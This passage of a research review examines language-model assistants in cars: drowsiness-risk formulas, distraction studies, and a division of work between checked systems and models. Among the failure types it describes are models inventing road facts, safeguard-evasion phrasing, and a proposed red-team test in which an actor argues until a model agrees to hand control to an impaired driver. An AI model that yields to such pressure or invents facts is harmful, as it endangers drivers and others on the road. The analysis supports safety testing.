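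The formula does worse with other combinations. On a freely moving road the traffic label adds only 0.02, so the same driver scores 0.59 even when every label is certain. The formula never rates her as high risk there, although falling asleep at motorway speed is more dangerous than in a jam. A sleeping face can also look peaceful. If the software labels her emotion "peace" and is 80% confident that she is dozing off, the total is 0.295 and she gets a gentle message.

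Adding up the four categories lets calm surroundings cancel out a fact that should be decisive on its own. Multiplying by confidence treats an uncertain emergency as a mild one, but the sensible response depends on how bad each mistake would be. If failing to warn a sleeping driver is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary warning, the car should warn her whenever the chance that she is asleep exceeds about 1%. A designer could fix both faults with a separate rule for "dozing off" that ignores the total.

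Inoshita's system also gives the model a short history, including how many of the last five readings were medium risk or higher. This should strengthen the message when danger persists, but the history wouldn't help the sleeping driver who looks peaceful, whose readings never reach medium.

The language model then writes a message of at most 15 words, phrased as a suggestion. Inoshita scored the messages for tone, relevance to the situation, brevity, mental load and acceptability, using formulas for some scores and GPT-5 for the rest. No driver heard a message, and Inoshita calls tests with drivers the most important next step.

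The scores give little reason to prefer the language models. Fixed templates, picked at random from three for each risk level, got the highest overall score, 0.795 out of 1, and the best of the five language models got 0.790. Inoshita discounts this because short templates automatically get full marks for brevity, and points instead to relevance, where the best model scored 0.730 and the templates 0.669. That gap is about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale that GPT-5 used, and three of the five models scored below the templates on relevance. In a separate check of the scoring, deliberately irrelevant sentences averaged 0.677, more than GPT-5-mini's real messages (0.653).

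The acceptability score also favors the wrong messages in an emergency. Its rule-based part starts at 0.5, subtracts 0.3 for an opening command and 0.2 for a word like "now", and adds 0.2 for a phrase like "would you". "Pull over now" therefore scores zero, and "Would you like a break?" scores 0.7. A message that names an exit or gives a distance loses points for mental load, though a sleepy driver may need that information. The voice experiments indicated that polite suggestions suit early notices, but an assistant tuned to this score would also make them to drivers who had fallen asleep.

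### Whether the conversation distracts

A 15-word warning takes little of the driver's attention, but an assistant built on a language model also invites longer conversations. The evidence on whether such conversations are dangerous looks contradictory at first.

In *ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025), 40 people, mostly students in their twenties, drove a simulator by hand for three sessions of about 15 minutes each. They drove once without a voice agent, once with a voice that spoke set lines after events such as a child running into the road, and once with a ChatGPT-based agent called CARA. CARA spoke the same set lines, played by a hidden operator, but drivers could also start a conversation by saying "Hey, CARA".

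People drove more steadily with CARA than alone. Their lane position varied about 16% less, their speeding up and slowing down 15% less, and their sideways acceleration 22% less. They were also steadier with CARA than with the scripted voice on all three measures, and 25 of 39 people liked CARA best.

Steady driving isn't necessarily safe driving. Earlier research has often found that mental load by itself makes people hold their lane more steadily, perhaps because they steer by habit while thinking about something else. Bond and colleagues do not report how fast drivers reacted when the child ran out, which would settle the question. Drivers also chose when to talk, so they could keep quiet when the road was busy. This is a good argument for letting the driver start the conversation, but we can learn little from it about an agent that interrupts her.

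*Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (2026) reports that talking to Gemini Live, Google's spoken version of Gemini, took about as much attention as hands-free tasks that researchers regard as low-risk. But the research company TRL found in 2020 that voice-operated infotainment slowed drivers' reactions more than alcohol did. Both findings can be right, because the Gemini study compares one voice task with another and could miss a slowdown that all voice tasks cause compared with driving in silence.

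According to Inoshita's summary, an experiment by Dittrich, Ko and Rieger (2025) found that an assistant's conversational style also affects how much it distracts the driver, and that natural conversation is not necessarily safe. In *Driving with voices* (2025), 84 people heard spoken reminders in a driving simulator, and a very formal, fixed style combined with an alto pitch caused the most stress and mental load.

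An agent that speaks first also has to choose when to speak. In a 2018 study of 29 drivers on real roads, researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, trained a model on data from the car and its surroundings to predict when a driver could safely handle a spoken task. Its predictions were right about 74% of the time. They are useful for timing a restaurant suggestion, but would be a poor reason to delay a safety warning. *When2Talk* (2026), which deals with passengers, frames the choice as whether to speak now, speak later or say nothing. It cites research in which interruptions during an activity caused more errors and anxiety than interruptions between activities.

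A natural break might be the end of a film scene for a driver at Level 3, or a straight stretch after a junction for a driver steering by hand. An assistant needs the car's driving data to detect the straight stretch, so one that works only from the phone can't time its remarks to it.

### Four ways the advice can go wrong

An assistant that doesn't distract the driver can still give bad advice. Kumar and colleagues sorted the possible failures of language-model driving assistants into 129 risk types and wrote a scenario and an unsafe question for each. Two reviewers then judged whether six models refused or guided the driver towards something safer. The models refused between 19% (DeepSeek-Chat and Mistral Small) and 58% (Gemma 2) of the "technical" questions.

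These figures are weak evidence about cars in late 2026, because the models are small or date from around 2024. The test also seems smaller than the taxonomy, with about 60 questions rather than 129, because nearly all the published percentages are multiples of 1/31, 1/12, 1/7 or 1/10, depending on the category. The taxonomy is more useful as a list of things to test, and four of its entries directly concern judging drivers and handing over control.

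The first problem is that these agents can invent facts. Drivers in Bond's study asked CARA what the speed limit was, why somebody behind was honking and whether they could overtake. CARA ran on a tablet behind the seat and apparently had no view of the simulated road, so it could only guess. MILD requires evidence for each action, which makes such guesses easier to catch. Without MILD's training, GPT-5 described a driver reversing in the rain as being in a "busy urban area", a claim that a program can check against the camera labels.

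Wrong legal advice is harder to catch because the right answer depends on the country, the car and the current driving mode. A driver who asks whether she may watch a film should hear "yes" while a Level 3 system is driving and "no" when the same car drops to Level 2. Kumar and colleagues list illegal advice and conflicts between countries' rules among the risks. MILD looks up the rules for the place and the driving mode instead of relying on what the model learned in training. This is the right approach, but Wang and colleagues have not dealt with cases where the search returns the wrong rule.

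The third failure is giving in to a driver who insists that she is fine. The taxonomy covers phrasing designed to get round a model's safeguards, but Kumar and colleagues did not test what happens when a driver keeps arguing. People will certainly try. Feng cites a study in which passengers negotiated with an automated car, and some tried to get round its refusal to speed even though they rated it favourably. A drunk driver has a stronger motive than those passengers and worse judgment. This would be easy to test in a simulator. Researchers could fix the sensor reading at "impaired", have an actor insist in increasingly plausible ways, and count the turns until the model agrees to hand over control.

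The final problem is delay. Kumar and colleagues list slow responses under load and silent timeouts, in which the system freezes without alerting anyone. The silent timeout is probably worse, since a driver who has asked a question may wait for the answer. In *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude* (Walford, 2026), three researchers connected leading language models to a rented Toyota Corolla and had them drive it round cones in a car park. The delay made the car move in short lurches. GPT-6 did best, but Walford still rates it below Waymo's driverless taxis. Models are improving quickly and a future one might drive smoothly, but general language models are currently poor candidates for any task that allows only a second or two.

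### Should the model decide, or only choose the words?

One argument for letting the model decide is that it can respond to combinations of conditions that no rule-writer anticipates. Inoshita gives the example of a driver who is tired, on the phone and changing lanes in heavy traffic. A conventional system says only "Please focus on driving", but a model can weigh all three conditions and suggest finishing the lane change first. MILD's ratings also suggest that people value advice that considers both the driver and the road.

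A system can adapt to the driver without a language model. Pakdamanian and colleagues, who built DeepTake, also built CAWA, which matched its warnings to what the driver was doing. According to Inoshita, CAWA, which predates the language-model designs, made takeovers safer and improved drivers' situation awareness.

The main argument for a simpler, checked system is that people can find its mistakes. Inoshita's formula gives a sleeping driver only a gentle message. This is a serious fault, but anyone who has the weights can find and correct it by hand in a few minutes. If a language model made the same misjudgment for one kind of face in one kind of traffic, testers might need thousands of clips to notice. An approval authority would face the same difficulty, since Regulation 157 requires the manufacturer to show how the car decides that a driver is available.

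A model that only words the messages can still influence the driver. Feng points out that "please look ahead" and "you can continue reading" give the driver different responsibilities, and that a paraphrase can change how certain or how permissive a message sounds. Suppose the checked system correctly decides that the driver must take over, but the model, trained to make suggestions, says "You might like to get ready to drive". The driver may keep reading. The takeover request should therefore be a fixed recording, which also avoids the delay of generating a message.

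A reasonable division of the work would look like this:

| Decision | Checked system | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Is the driver fit to drive? | Decides from sensors and fixed rules | Can raise a concern but never dismiss one |
| When must she take over? | Decides | No part |
| What does the takeover request say? | Plays a fixed recording | No part |
| What should she hear minutes earlier? | Supplies the facts and the deadline | Words the notice and answers questions |
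| Music, small talk, finding a hotel | Can silence the assistant | Decides |

The first row is a compromise that lets the car act on an admission of drinking but not on an assurance that the driver is fine. It also lets the model catch cases the rules miss, such as the peaceful-looking sleeper. However, it can cause false alarms. The model might misunderstand a joke about needing a drink, or a child in the back might say "Mum's drunk" to make the car pull over. The checked system should ask for confirmation before doing anything as drastic as stopping, or start with something mild, such as making emergency braking more sensitive.

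Feng points out that talking takes time while the car keeps moving, a problem this division doesn't solve, and proposes planning the dialogue and the driving together. Before asking a question, the software would work out what information the answer is likely to provide, how long it can wait, and what the car will do if the answer is unclear or never comes. It would ask only if the answer is worth the time and attention it takes, and the car would have to remain safe throughout the exchange, not just after the reply.

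Suppose that a Level 3 car travelling at 130 km/h is 1,500 metres from roadworks. It needs the last 524 metres for the formal takeover request and, if nobody responds, the stop. That leaves 27 seconds for talking, or six or seven turns at four seconds each. If the car eases off to 80 km/h when it starts talking, it needs only 284 metres for the request and the stop, and has about 50 seconds to talk. Software that planned the car's speed as well as the conversation could therefore slow down to allow more time to talk, instead of cutting the conversation short. Slowing to 80 km/h in fast traffic is also risky, so the planner would have to weigh that risk against the benefit of a better-prepared driver.

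There is no good estimate yet of how much a conversation improves the takeover, even from the Zoe trial. Feng suggests comparing a system that plans dialogue and driving together with one whose dialogue and driving software were designed separately, giving both the same sensors and the same amount of time. The researchers would count unnecessary interruptions, missed chances to prepare the driver, and handovers that failed after the software had confidently judged the driver ready.
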